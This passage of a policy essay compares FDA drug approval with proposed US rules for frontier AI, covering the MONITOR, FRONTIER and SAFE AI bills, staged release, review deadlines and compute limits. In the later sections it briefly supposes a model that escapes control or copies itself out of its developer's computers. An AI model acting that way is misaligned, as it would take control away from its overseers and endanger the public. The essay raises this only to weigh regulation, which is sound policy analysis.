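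The idea is older than Hinton's remarks. Carpenter and Ezell discussed whether AI needs its own FDA in a 2024 paper. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that cites their paper, recommends seriously considering approval rules for the most advanced models, but only after the government has made several preparations. It also notes that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Those approvals are for particular medical purposes, whereas a general model can write software, give legal advice and design proteins.

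It is hard to say what an AI company should have to prove. A heart drug has to reduce deaths or heart attacks in a trial, but no accepted trial shows that a model will stay under human control. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but he thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature. Test results would serve as surrogate endpoints, which can mislead. The heart-rhythm drugs in CAST suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths.

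AI may also need approval earlier than drugs do. A drug in a company's laboratory endangers very few people, so the FDA can wait until the company wants to test or sell it. A highly capable AI might do harm while only its developers are using it. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release.

Others would rather not create an agency like the FDA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* discusses a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) proposes independent standards and audits instead of a regulator under White House control. Accusations of favouritism over the FDA's priority vouchers give some support to the worry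 about White House control.

### The bills before Congress

Congress has moved towards stronger powers over AI in autumn 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it is under current law.

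*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Power over release | Direct limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | No |
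| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet federal standards; government can block them | Yes |

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a plan from three House members. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, which is as long as the entire period of rapid AI progress in the scenario Gan studied.

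The MONITOR Act requires approval before an AI model is released, much as the 1962 drug law did for new drugs. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the government block a release, much like the 1938 law, under which a drug was approved if the FDA did not respond. If the AI regulator is short of staff, useful models will wait under the MONITOR Act, while dangerous ones may get through under the FRONTIER Act. Which is worse depends mostly on whether the government can still stop a model after its release.

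### Making a deferral cheaper

The user-fee law sped up drug reviews largely by paying for more reviewers, and more reviewers would also speed up AI reviews, whatever harm people fear. Copying the law's deadlines would be riskier. Drugs approved just before a deadline more often needed severe warnings or withdrawal later, but doctors could stop prescribing them. If an AI regulator misses a deadline for a model that might escape control, the safer default is to keep the model on hold, even though this loses much of the speed that deadlines are meant to provide.

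Staged release depends even more on harm being limited and reversible. AIDS patients could get unapproved drugs because a mistake would mainly hurt people who had accepted the risk. An AI company could offer a new model to a few hundred laboratories before the public, which might expose bad medical advice or weak protection against hackers. Staged release would not help much against a model able to copy itself out of the company's computers, because giving a single user access might be enough for it to escape. Accelerated approval has the same weakness, since it relies on withdrawing the drug if later evidence is bad.

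Exceptions for beneficial uses are more promising. Amodei's waiting period distinguishes using a model for medicine from using it to build a stronger one, much as the FDA limited moricizine to life-threatening heart rhythms. The wait is also easier to enforce than a limit on risk. Gan points out that the regulator only has to know which model the company's researchers are using, and doesn't have to measure risk.

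Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would exempt small training runs and keep existing AI applications available. Medium-sized runs would need approval and monitoring, and runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal. Some models released in 2025 already exceeded that limit, so new general models as large as those would be illegal too. Specialised medical models might fit under the limit, and the more that did, the fewer lives would be lost because of a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would still give up some useful AI.

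Governments could also shorten the other stages between discovering a drug and giving it to patients. A delay of 126 days is about 3 percent of the ten and a half years that a new drug typically spends in human trials and review. Operation Warp Speed saved far more time than that by overlapping trials and building factories early, and neither step required weaker evidence that the vaccines worked. Patients would gain from such changes whether or not anyone slows AI, because a cure discovered tomorrow would still have to go through human trials.
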